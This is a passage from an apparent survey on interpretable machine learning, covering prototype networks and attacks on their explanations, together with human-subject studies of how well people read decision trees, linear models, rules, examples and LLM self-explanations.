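The largest loss in accuracy was 3.5 percentage points, and both VGG networks improved. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, but the reader has three times as many prototypes to go through. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, accuracy differed from the ordinary network's by at most 3 points.

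Prototype networks can lose much more accuracy on ImageNet than on narrow tasks such as identifying birds or cars. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *ProDG* that most prototype networks don't scale to ImageNet. InfoDisent, a later method that does, lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 80.8% to 67.8%, but lowered that of ConvNeXt-L, a newer network, by only 1.3 points.

### Wrapper boxes and EBE-DNN

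It takes less computation to train an ordinary network and replace only its last step. Su, Li and Lease (2023) did this with three language models in *Wrapper Boxes*. They ran every training text through a fine-tuned model, averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over the text, and fitted a simple classifier to these averages. One version gives a new text the most common label among the nearest training texts. Another uses a decision tree to assign the new text to a leaf, then takes the most common label among the training texts in that leaf. A third groups the training texts into two or three clusters and uses the most common label in the closest one.

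Tests of the wrappers used ToxiGen, which has 9,900 statements that people rated for toxicity, and e-SNLI, which has about 569,000 pairs of sentences. For e-SNLI, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the range across the three language models.

| Final classifier | ToxiGen accuracy | e-SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.9% to 82.8% | 90.3% to 91.8% |
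| Nearest neighbours | 0 to +1.0 points | −0.8 to +0.1 points |
| Decision tree | −0.2 to +0.3 points | −0.9 to +0.2 points |
| Clusters | −1.0 to −0.2 points | −2.8 to −0.1 points |

With the best language model, the tree's accuracy on ToxiGen was only 0.2 points lower than the original network's, but the tree caught 62% of the toxic statements, compared with 74% for the network. Only a quarter of the statements are toxic, so a classifier can miss many of them and still be accurate overall.

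Showing a user all the texts that voted explains the vote faithfully, but a leaf may hold too many texts to read. According to Su and colleagues, a developer can show them all, show only a few and make the explanation less faithful, or let only a few vote, which may reduce accuracy.

Su and colleagues also looked for sets of training texts whose removal would change a decision. With nearest neighbours they always found one, with a median size of 211 texts for ToxiGen and about 78 for e-SNLI. An earlier method based on influence functions, applied to logistic regression, found one for 27% of ToxiGen cases and fewer than 1% of e-SNLI cases. This test is easier than the retraining in the previous section because they removed the texts only from the nearest-neighbour vote. The language model had already learned from those texts, and its activations stayed the same.

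A wrapper's neighbours explain the wrapper's own decisions, which can differ from the original network's. If a company keeps using the original network and only displays the wrapper's neighbours, they are again an after-the-fact explanation of the network's decisions.

In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) applied the nearest-neighbour version to images and called it EBE-DNN. They trained ResNet-18 on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. EBE-DNN then predicted an image's class by an equally weighted vote among the *k* training images with the most similar activations. Setting *k* to ten worked well for CIFAR-10.

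The choice of layer affected accuracy much more than the number of neighbours did. For digits, all but one of the 20 layers gave better accuracy than the network. For CIFAR-10, layers 16 and 19 roughly matched the network, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15. Dong and colleagues compared the layers on the test images, so a developer who has to pick one in advance may get lower accuracy.

The explanation also depends on which layer is used. For a photograph of a blue car, the early layers returned blue and white pictures, the middle layers returned cars with a similar front, and the deep layers returned more varied cars.

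### Similar to the network, but not to people

People can read the last step of all these designs, but the similarities it uses come from many layers that nobody has read. "This looks like that" is informative only if the network scores the two things as similar for reasons that a person would recognise. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, split this into two requirements and tested both on ProtoPNet. Patches that the network scores as similar should look similar to people, and vice versa.

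To test the first requirement, Hoffmann and colleagues took bird photographs that the network classified correctly and changed the pixel values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They used a search algorithm to choose changes that would move a prototype's best match to a different place. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head had matched the head in the photograph. After the change, it matched the stomach with an even higher score, and the network still named the right species. They tried to move the five strongest matches in each of 200 photographs. At least one moved in 99.5% of the photographs for a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18, and in 93% for one built on ResNet-34.

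Unlike such noise, the JPEG compression used in the second experiment is common in everyday photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, which left faint marks that people hardly notice. The networks were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the originals. The similarity scores of the best-matching prototypes also fell sharply, although the birds looked the same.

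The networks had evidently learned to use the compression marks to help identify the species. But the explanation showed one bird's head next to another, so a user would naturally assume that the shape or colour mattered. People can at least check such an explanation against what they know about birds. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where scanners leave their own noise and doctors might hope to learn something new from the network.

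Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced the bird prototypes in ProtoViT, a transformer-based successor of ProtoPNet, with patches from car photographs. For each prototype they chose the patch with the closest vector, and after the replacement they trained the network a little more. The most accurate version still recognised 85.7% of the birds, down from 87.2%. A second version fell from 86.1% to 83.6%, and the smallest from 84.5% to 77.8%. One explanation matched a bird's eye to a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

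No honest developer would use car patches as prototypes for birds, and Baniecki and Biecek deliberately picked the closest ones, so it makes sense that the sum still gave accurate classifications. But the result also means that a network can be accurate even if its prototype pictures have nothing to do with the task. Anyone would notice a headlight among the prototypes, whereas a bird picture that matched for an equally strange reason would look sensible.

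### A few prototypes may not settle the decision

Another problem is that ProtoPNet's explanations usually show only the prototypes most similar to the input. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* with an invented network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first photo | Similarity, second photo |
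|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The network gives the first photograph 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so it chooses royal. It gives the second 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so it chooses emperor. An explanation that shows only the top prototype would show the royal beak, with a score of 8, for both photographs.

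Soria and colleagues then calculated how many of the top prototypes a user would need to see before no other decision was possible. For ProtoPNets trained on photographs, the average was 25 for cars, 78 for pets and 239 for birds. When the network misclassified a bird, the average rose to 352. Ten prototypes were usually enough only for handwritten digits.

*Tell me why* (2025) proposes reporting what fraction of the prediction the displayed prototypes account for. That would warn users when the list is very incomplete, but it isn't a guarantee. In the penguin example, the royal beak supplies 80 of the 115 points for royal in both photographs.

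### How far the repairs go

Hoffmann and colleagues tried two repairs. Training on deliberately altered photographs reduced the success of their first attack from 99.5% to 34% for ResNet-18, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. The JPEG problem was easier to reduce. When they compressed randomly chosen training photographs of every species, the same type of network was 76.3% accurate on the originals and 74.7% on the compressed set. This repair works well if the developers know about the JPEG marks, but the explanation doesn't indicate that there are any to look for.

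*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) introduces two measurements. The consistency score is the share of prototypes that reliably match the same body part in different photographs of a species. The stability score measures how often prototypes still match the same part after noise is added. Existing networks scored so poorly that Huang and colleagues called them insufficiently interpretable. Their own network uses its early layers, which preserve position better, to correct the later ones, and it counts each prototype only towards its own species. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports further gains over earlier work of up to 9.4 points in consistency and 23.7 in stability.

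These repairs address the error in which a head prototype matched a stomach. They don't address matches caused by compression marks, because a prototype can match the head in every image and still do so for the wrong reason.

Other successors need fewer prototypes to settle a decision. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, compared five designs on the bird photographs.

| Design | Main difference | Accuracy | Average number of top prototypes needed |
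|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | (original design) | 83.9% | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | Each prototype is a bell-shaped cloud, not a point | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | Species share prototypes, and background matches count less | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | Similarity depends on the angle between vectors | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | Few weights, none of them negative | 82.7% | 18 |

PIP-Net needs by far the fewest prototypes to explain a decision, though the number varies a lot between photographs. It omits the step that replaces each prototype with a training patch. Each prototype is instead one number in the network's activations, illustrated with patches where that number is high. PIP-Net's explanations are therefore less closely tied to particular examples than those of the other designs.

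Other repairs are meant to make the matches more meaningful. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a second method to explain the prototypes ProtoPNet has learned. LucidPPN is designed to separate colour from shape. This comes closest to answering the criticism because it could show a user which of the two mattered. However, *OPAL* (2026) points out that LucidPPN depends on another model to find the parts of the object, so the user again has to trust a network that nobody has read.

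*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) uses a geometric constraint to keep prototypes from all settling on the same telltale region. This gives the user more varied evidence, but no more information about why each patch matched. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) argues that prototypes may capture recurring visual patterns instead of concepts people use, and grounds each concept in an explicit image so that people can inspect it.

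*Engram Memory Network* (2026) picks prototypes that look more like the input. It improved on the best earlier network by an average of 17% on two automatic measures that approximate human judgements of similarity. That helps with Hoffmann and colleagues' first requirement. In the JPEG experiment, however, the explanation was misleading because the pictures already looked alike.

ProDG, a method by Borycki and colleagues, rotates the activations near the output of a finished network so that each number, or channel, responds as far as possible to a single visual feature. It cancels the rotation in the final weights, so the network's outputs stay exactly the same. On ImageNet, ResNet-34 is 73.3% accurate with or without ProDG. The method then adjusts the prompts of an image generator until the generated pictures activate one channel strongly and the others weakly. For a new photograph, it finds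 the channels that contributed most to the decision and shows the pictures generated for them.

This makes ProDG useful to a hospital that can't share its patients' scans, and in a small study people used its pictures to pick the right explanation more often than chance. But the pictures are generated rather than taken from the training data, and they play no part in the decision. They only illustrate the channels that contribute to the output, so ProDG returns to explaining a network after the fact. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may do poorly on concepts it never learned to draw. For example, a generator that makes only clean pictures might never reveal that a channel responds to compression marks.

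## Experiments in which people work through simple models

A bank could replace its neural network with a short decision tree or formula, so that its loan officers no longer have to wonder why the software matched two files. This helps only if the officers can read the tree or formula. Researchers have tested this mostly with volunteers from online platforms, who often get the output wrong even when the model is very small.

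### Running a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network, in random order. The models had two to five inputs with names like "a" and "b", so outside knowledge didn't help. The researchers made up the data and kept it simple enough that all three kinds of model were 100% accurate.

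The decision tree was an ordinary branching diagram. For the logistic regression, participants did the multiplications and additions on a worksheet. They then put the total into a formula that they could paste into Google's search bar, and answered "yes" if the result was above 0.5. The network had a hidden layer of three units, and its worksheet repeated these steps for every unit, with one page per layer.

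Participants next saw the same input with one value slightly changed, such as −89 instead of −85, and had to give the new output. For the logistic regression and the network, they could look at their earlier calculations but had no boxes for redoing them. Guessing would score about 50% on either question.

Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly.

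| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The tree did significantly better than both other models on both questions. Logistic regression did significantly better than the network on the changed input, but not on the original one. The researchers had considered 28 statistical tests, so they multiplied each p-value (the probability of a difference that large arising by chance) by 28. For the comparison between logistic regression and the network on the original input, this gave 1.3, so the uncorrected value was just under 0.05. On the changed input, people's answers about the network were not significantly better than guessing.

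The percentages overstate people's ability. If everyone who couldn't work out an answer guessed, a score of 64% means that only about 27% of participants worked out what the logistic regression would do with the original input. The same assumption gives 54% for the tree and 20% for the network.

Some of this is due to the worksheets. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't understand them, and an officer with a spreadsheet wouldn't have to do the arithmetic. The format also favoured trees when the input changed, because people could follow the diagram again from the top.

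### Operation count

Slack and colleagues also measured difficulty in a way that applies to any type of model, by counting the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on one input. In a tree, each test takes three operations (looking up the input, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with the cut-off), and the leaf takes two more. A path with five tests therefore takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32, so the same tree can be easy to follow for one applicant and hard for another. For a logistic regression or a network, the count was the same for every input.

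People took longer on all three models when there were more operations, and some spent over 30 minutes on the network. For trees, accuracy also fell as the number of operations rose, but there was no clear trend in accuracy for the other two models.

People consistently failed with the largest networks, which suggests a limit of roughly 100 operations. However, none of the trees or logistic regressions required that many, so the failures may have had more to do with the type of model than with the number of operations. Counting operations also gives a comparison with a cut-off the same weight as a multiplication of two decimals, which is much harder for most people.

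### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Two equally long sets of rules can differ in how hard they are to read. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied several kinds of complexity separately. They wrote rules by hand about which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens. One rule linked rainy weather and a grumpy or calm mood to dairy or vegetables. Participants chose a recommendation, checked one, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation was right.

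The team recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't stop for long breaks. Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept (a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly) added about six seconds. Repeating a single condition in several rules made little difference.

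People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept wherever it applied than when the rules named it and defined it on a separate line. A bank that defines "high-risk customer" once and then uses the phrase throughout its rules may therefore make the rules shorter but slower to read.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the difficulty showed up as extra time because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. People were less accurate, and usually slower, when they had to consider a changed fact than when they had to choose a recommendation.

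### Trees or weights

Slack's results suggest that trees are easier to read than linear models, but in a more recent experiment this depended on the data. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, trained small neural networks to classify mushrooms and wines from six measurements. They then fitted a small tree and a linear model to imitate each network. Their 340 participants saw the tree, the linear weights or a mixture of the two, and predicted the network's output in 40 cases. On some trials, participants had to rely on memory.

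For mushrooms, people who could see the tree were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. The researchers chose cases where the imitations agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who read the explanation perfectly would have scored about 90%. When people worked from memory, accuracy with the tree dropped to 63.9% for both mushrooms and wines. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as they did with the weights in view, and for wines they scored 72.3% from memory, higher than the tree group.

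Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the tree's advantage on the mushroom data partly to its slightly smaller size and partly to more nonlinear patterns in the data. Trees with two levels of tests were not significantly easier than trees with three, and linear models with three weights were not significantly easier than those with six.

The researchers had also asked 24 students to think aloud. Some who saw weights did rough multiplication and ignored small terms. Others skipped the arithmetic and noted only whether each weight was positive or negative and whether the input looked high or low. Both groups made predictions without meeting Lipton's strict standard of simulatability.

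Participants in the main experiment also had to change one measurement so that the network would give the opposite output. For wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. For mushrooms, the difference was not significant. Many participants may have misread the explanation, but the explanation could also be wrong. Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated people's reasoning and found that changes succeeded more often when they went well past the point where the imitation would switch its output. This suggests that the network switched at a different point. An officer using such a tree might tell Ana to reduce her debts to just under the tree's cut-off, and the bank's network might refuse her again.

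### Plots and scorecards

People read additive models through plots. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) proposes using features such as curve length to estimate how much mental effort a plot requires, though it says this captures only one part of interpretability.

In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues asked 108 people to play managers of a bike-sharing company and interpret an additive model of demand. For some participants, software chose a version of the model to suit each person from 92 that had similar accuracy but different inputs and curves. These participants ended up with quite different versions, but the personalization didn't significantly improve the insights they drew from the plots. Both groups reported understanding the models well, which is encouraging but weaker evidence of understanding than a correct prediction.

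Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with a loan-default formula that is transparent but hard to read, because it multiplies 42 inputs, each raised to its own power. They simplified such formulas into shorter rules and scorecards. One scorecard gives an applicant 5 points for using a lot of their available credit, 3 for a short time in employment and 1 for being young, and flags anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant who meets the first two conditions scores 8 and is flagged.

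Finance professionals and AI researchers found the simplified forms more readable, but the two groups preferred different ones. The simpler rules could still predict defaults or fraud well but rank applicants differently from the original formula. So an officer who reads the scorecard is reading the actual model only if the bank also uses the scorecard to make decisions.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

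In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who can predict a model's output use its advice better. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. One version used only two inputs:

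price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used eight inputs. Some participants saw an open model, which displayed its weights, and others saw a closed one, which displayed only its prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers made sure both versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the model looked.

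In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. Except for a comparison group that had no model, they first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The results for the ten ordinary apartments were:

| Model shown | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average gap between own estimate and model's prediction |
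|---|---|---|
| Open, two inputs | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Open, eight inputs | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Closed, two inputs | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Closed, eight inputs | $239,000 | $151,000 |

As expected, people were best at predicting the open model with two inputs. They were worst at predicting the open model with eight, so showing the weights helped only when there were few of them. People expressed slightly more confidence in the open two-input model than in the closed eight-input one, but they didn't follow it significantly more closely. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model alone was more accurate than the people using it. People with a model were off by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, compared with $331,000 for people without one.

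The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. One was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-input formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or about $1.5 million, which the researchers were confident was far too high. Anyone reading the formula could see that the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. Even so, people who saw an open model stayed significantly closer to its prediction than people who saw a closed one. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People who saw an open model also stayed closer to its prediction when 750 new participants did the experiment with prices a tenth as high.

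The difference disappeared when another 1,000 people estimated the prices of all the apartments themselves before they saw the model. The researchers considered two explanations for the earlier difference. One was that people who understood the model had correctly guessed it would give a high price. This guess was still on the screen when they made their own estimate, and may have pulled that estimate up. The other was information overload, since people may not have noticed how odd the apartment was with so many numbers on the screen.

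To separate these, the researchers ran a final experiment in which 800 people used the two-input model without the guessing step. For the same three-bathroom apartment, the average estimate was $1.43 million with the open model and $1.32 million with the closed one. When a message warned that the apartment might be an outlier, both averages fell to $1.27 million.

Overload is the better explanation, since the difference persisted without a guess on the screen and a simple warning removed it. But the researchers didn't track what people looked at or ask them to think aloud. Overload should also be worse with eight weights than with two, yet the number of inputs had no strong effect on how well people corrected the mistakes. The practical advice is easier to support because it doesn't depend on why the steps work. A bank could ask its officers for their own judgement first and flag unusual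 applicants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the weights until someone asks for them, but they didn't test this.

### Experts and full-sized models

Loan officers might do better or worse than the participants in these experiments. Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of their recruits, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check. The general public would probably do worse than the people who remained. But an officer who uses the same scorecard every day for a year might do much better than someone who sees it for the first time in a half-hour session.

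Real models can also be much larger. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) calculates that an ensemble of 500 trees, each six tests deep, would take 32,000 rules to write out. Researchers have practical reasons to test much smaller models. *ReShap* (2026), for example, tested 50 people on a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man, and limited the study to one game, one model and four trials to keep the effort manageable. Success with a small tree is therefore weak evidence of how people would cope with hundreds of rules, even with plenty of time.

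A more serious limitation is that the experiments use meaningless inputs and imaginary aliens. This keeps the comparison fair, but it also prevents participants from using prior knowledge to recognise a bad model, as experts do. Caruana's team, for example, needed medical knowledge to notice the asthma problem. A participant who sees a negative weight on "b" has no reason to think the weight is wrong, however well they can do the arithmetic.

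Experts who audit a model also have a different task from people who use it for one decision at a time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the weights that their model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they used this to design some of the apartments it would misprice. Many participants saw the same formula, but nobody had asked them to look for its flaws.

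## Experiments on whether examples or rules help people predict a model

When a bank's network is too large for its loan officers to run by hand, the software can still show them a rule or a few past cases with each decision. The most direct comparison of these two options is *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), in which healthy people imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose before a meal. An invented advice system suggested a higher or lower dose than usual.

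Each situation listed three of nine possible factors, six of which could affect the advice. In the first experiment, the reasons for a lower dose were more than one unit of alcohol, more than 17 minutes of exercise, or diarrhoea and nausea. The reasons for a higher dose were less than six hours of sleep, a temperature above 26 °C, or feeling more than a little tense. Water, caffeine and mood made no difference.

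One group saw a rule with each piece of advice, another saw two past cases, and a third saw only the advice. For example, when the advice was a lower dose on a cold day, the rule group read that the dose was lower because the temperature was below 10 °C, and that it would be normal above 30 °C. The example group read that the same advice had proved correct the day before at 7 °C, while a normal dose had proved correct two months earlier at 31 °C. The second case works like a counterfactual example, so people could compare two outcomes.

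The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and made sure they described the system correctly. Software that explains a real network may pick a misleading rule or unhelpful examples, so this experiment tested rules and examples under favorable conditions.

### Rules and examples for insulin advice

The first experiment had 45 participants, 15 in each group. They went through 18 situations with the system's advice, then saw 30 new ones without advice or explanations. For each new situation, they predicted what the system would advise and chose which of the three factors determined that advice. A second experiment, with 45 different people, tested whether explanations led to better decisions.

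| Measure | Rules compared with no explanation | Examples compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the decisive factor | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.796) |
| Predicting the advice | No significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.264) | (same test) |
| Feeling of understanding | Higher (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.283) |
| Following the advice | More often (p = 0.049) | More often (p < 0.001) |
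| Making correct decisions | No significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.192) | (same test) |

Rules helped people name the decisive factor but didn't significantly improve their predictions. Participants said they had trouble applying either kind of explanation to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held.

People's sense of how well they understood did not predict how well they actually understood. Its correlation with correct predictions was −0.007, and its correlation with naming the right factor was 0.19, which was not statistically significant. A bank that surveyed its loan officers about a new explanation tool could therefore get positive answers from officers who had learned little from it.

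In the second experiment, the system's cut-offs were slightly wrong. For example, the correct temperature cut-off was still 26 °C, but the system used 31 °C, so it could give bad advice on a 28 °C day. Participants made 18 practice decisions, 12 of them with correct advice from the system, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then made 30 more decisions with advice and explanations but no feedback.

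Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, including when it was wrong. The result for rules depends on leaving out one participant, who followed the advice only a third of the time. Examples seemed somewhat more persuasive than rules, as the researchers had expected, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068). In discussions afterwards, participants said that they valued the rules for being explicit and that the examples made them trust the system.

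The null results don't rule out a moderate benefit from examples, because the groups were so small. With 15 people in each, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or larger, which is a big effect for a few lines of text.

The task was also easy. People who saw no explanations named the decisive factor correctly almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most adults can work out that alcohol or exercise might matter more than how much water someone has had, so there was little left to learn from the examples. Van der Waa and colleagues add that people need time to infer a cut-off from examples, and 18 situations may have been too few. Some participants also didn't understand why the display highlighted one of the factors, which may have made both formats less useful.

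The experiment did not show participants a full list of the system's conditions, which would probably have been the best explanation. There were only six, and anyone with the list could have worked out most of the system's advice. One participant told the researchers that they needed to know the system's rules. A rule explaining a single decision gives only one of the conditions, so people had to put the rest together from memory. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of two ways to explain one decision at a time, but it provides little evidence about reading a whole simple model.

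### Five methods on real networks

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations of real networks. One network judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive or negative. Another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten came back to try a different combination of data and method. Exclusions left 39 tests and more than 2,100 predictions.

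They compared five kinds of explanation:

- *LIME* showed the weights of five inputs in a linear model fitted around the case.
- *Anchor* gave a rule under which the network would very probably produce the same output.
- *Decision boundary* changed the input step by step until the output flipped, which produces a counterfactual example.
- *Prototype* showed the most similar prototype, along with scores for up to six parts of the input.
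- *Composite* combined the other four.

In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the prediction task on the same new inputs. In the other test, they saw an input and the network's output, and predicted the network's output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

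Hase and Bansal tested people on different cases from the ones they explained, so an explanation couldn't reveal the answer, as LIME would by displaying the predicted probability. They also balanced the cases the network got right with those it got wrong, so people couldn't do well just by judging each film review themselves.

The table shows how many percentage points each method added. The first two columns of results group the answers by type of data, and the last two group the same answers by type of test.

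| Method | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Average accuracy before explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.032. The margins of error ranged from 8 to 13 points, so most of the results in the table could reflect a useful improvement, no effect or some harm. In 20 comparisons, about one should look significant by chance. The correction that Slack and colleagues used would have raised the two p-values to 0.28 and 0.64. About four people tried each combination of method and data, so one unusually quick student could also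 make a method look good.

The gain from prototypes is the best evidence so far that examples can help people predict a network, and it came in the harder kind of test, where the input changes. A plausible reason is that people could check whether the edited input still resembled the prototype. But the explanation also included feature scores, so the prototype may not account for the whole gain. The prototypes also came from a different network, which Hase and Bansal had built to give each input the class of its nearest prototype. The result is therefore stronger evidence for networks that decide by comparing inputs with examples than for adding similar examples to the output of an ordinary network.

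LIME probably helped with the income records because a weight on one person's education or working hours can also apply to the next person. A weight on a word in one film review doesn't help with a review that lacks the word. No method clearly helped with the reviews.

The composite explanations, which combined all the other kinds, had no significant effect on accuracy in either type of data, although participants rated them among the best. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much these helped them with edited inputs. Van der Waa and colleagues found something similar about the feeling of understanding, in a quite different task.

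### Typical cases, odd cases and near misses

The choice of examples may matter as much as showing examples at all. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* that people tend to overgeneralise from typical cases, so their method, MMD-critic, selects criticisms as well as prototypes.

The method needs a similarity score $k(x, x')$ for every pair of data points. It picks prototypes one at a time so that they match the overall distribution of the data as closely as possible. To find criticisms, it then looks for points where the following difference is furthest from zero:

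(average similarity to all the data) − (average similarity to the prototypes)

Suppose 40 of a bank's 100 customers are employees, 40 are retired and 20 are self-employed. Two customers have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. The prototypes are one employee and one retired customer. For each customer, the method subtracts the average similarity to the prototypes from the average similarity to all customers. The difference is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for employees and retired customers, and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for the self-employed, so the first criticism would be a self-employed customer. The method also favours criticisms that differ from each other, so that the user doesn't see several similar cases.

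In the pilot study that favoured prototypes with criticisms, people assigned new images to one of two groups. They first saw either all the images in each group, a random sample, prototypes alone, or prototypes with criticisms. One participant said the combination caused "less confusion from trying to discover hidden patterns in a ton of images". Only three people took part, answering 21 questions each, so the study mainly shows that the idea is worth testing.

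The pilot task was also about groups of images and did not involve a network's decisions. A participant could learn what belonged in each group without learning anything about how a network would sort the images. Kim and colleagues suggest that the method could be useful for evaluating a trained model if the similarity score came from that model.

A near miss, a case that narrowly fails to belong to a category, is another kind of informative example. Two pillars with a roof form an arch, for example, but not if the pillars touch. In 1970, the computer scientist Patrick Winston showed that near misses help a program learn concepts faster. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, use near misses to explain rules that a program has already learned. Their software replaces part of a rule with its opposite and looks for a real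 case that fits the changed rule. If the rule defines a grandfather as a male parent of a parent, the software replaces "male" with "female" and finds a grandmother.

In one experiment, 73 people were asked to explain the word "grandfather" to an imaginary friend called Kate, who had grown up with different definitions of family relations. They compared a general rule, an example (Ian is the father of Kate's father), a near miss (Kate's grandmother) and a far miss (Ian's grandson). For each of the six possible pairs, they chose the more helpful explanation. They also rated from 1 to 5 how well each type served three purposes.

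| Explanation | Share of its comparisons won | General concept | Particular case | What the concept excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 86% | 4.97 | 4.14 | 2.95 |
| Example | 74% | 4.52 | 4.70 | 2.62 |
| Near miss | 34% | 2.93 | 2.49 | 4.30 |
| Far miss | 6% | 2.19 | 2.37 | 3.67 |

When people chose between pairs of explanations, they most often preferred a rule with an example, followed by a rule with a near miss. Near misses ranked low overall, even though a contrasting case can rule out more explanations than another case of the same kind, as in the earlier example of the four lending rules. People did recognise this advantage when asked what the concept excludes.

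These are only preferences, and the two experiments above give good reason not to treat preferences as understanding. Nearly everyone in the study already knew what a grandfather was, so they were judging what would help someone else. An officer who doesn't know what makes a network reject an applicant might find near misses much more useful, but Rabold and colleagues didn't test that.

### Explanations in the model's own words

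A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, and these take less effort to read than a set of past cases. The reasons may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. They could still help people predict the model, for example by stating a principle that it also applies to other questions.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether GPT-4's reasons for an answer helped 28 volunteers predict its other answers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. Adding GPT-4's reasons raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct guesses out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

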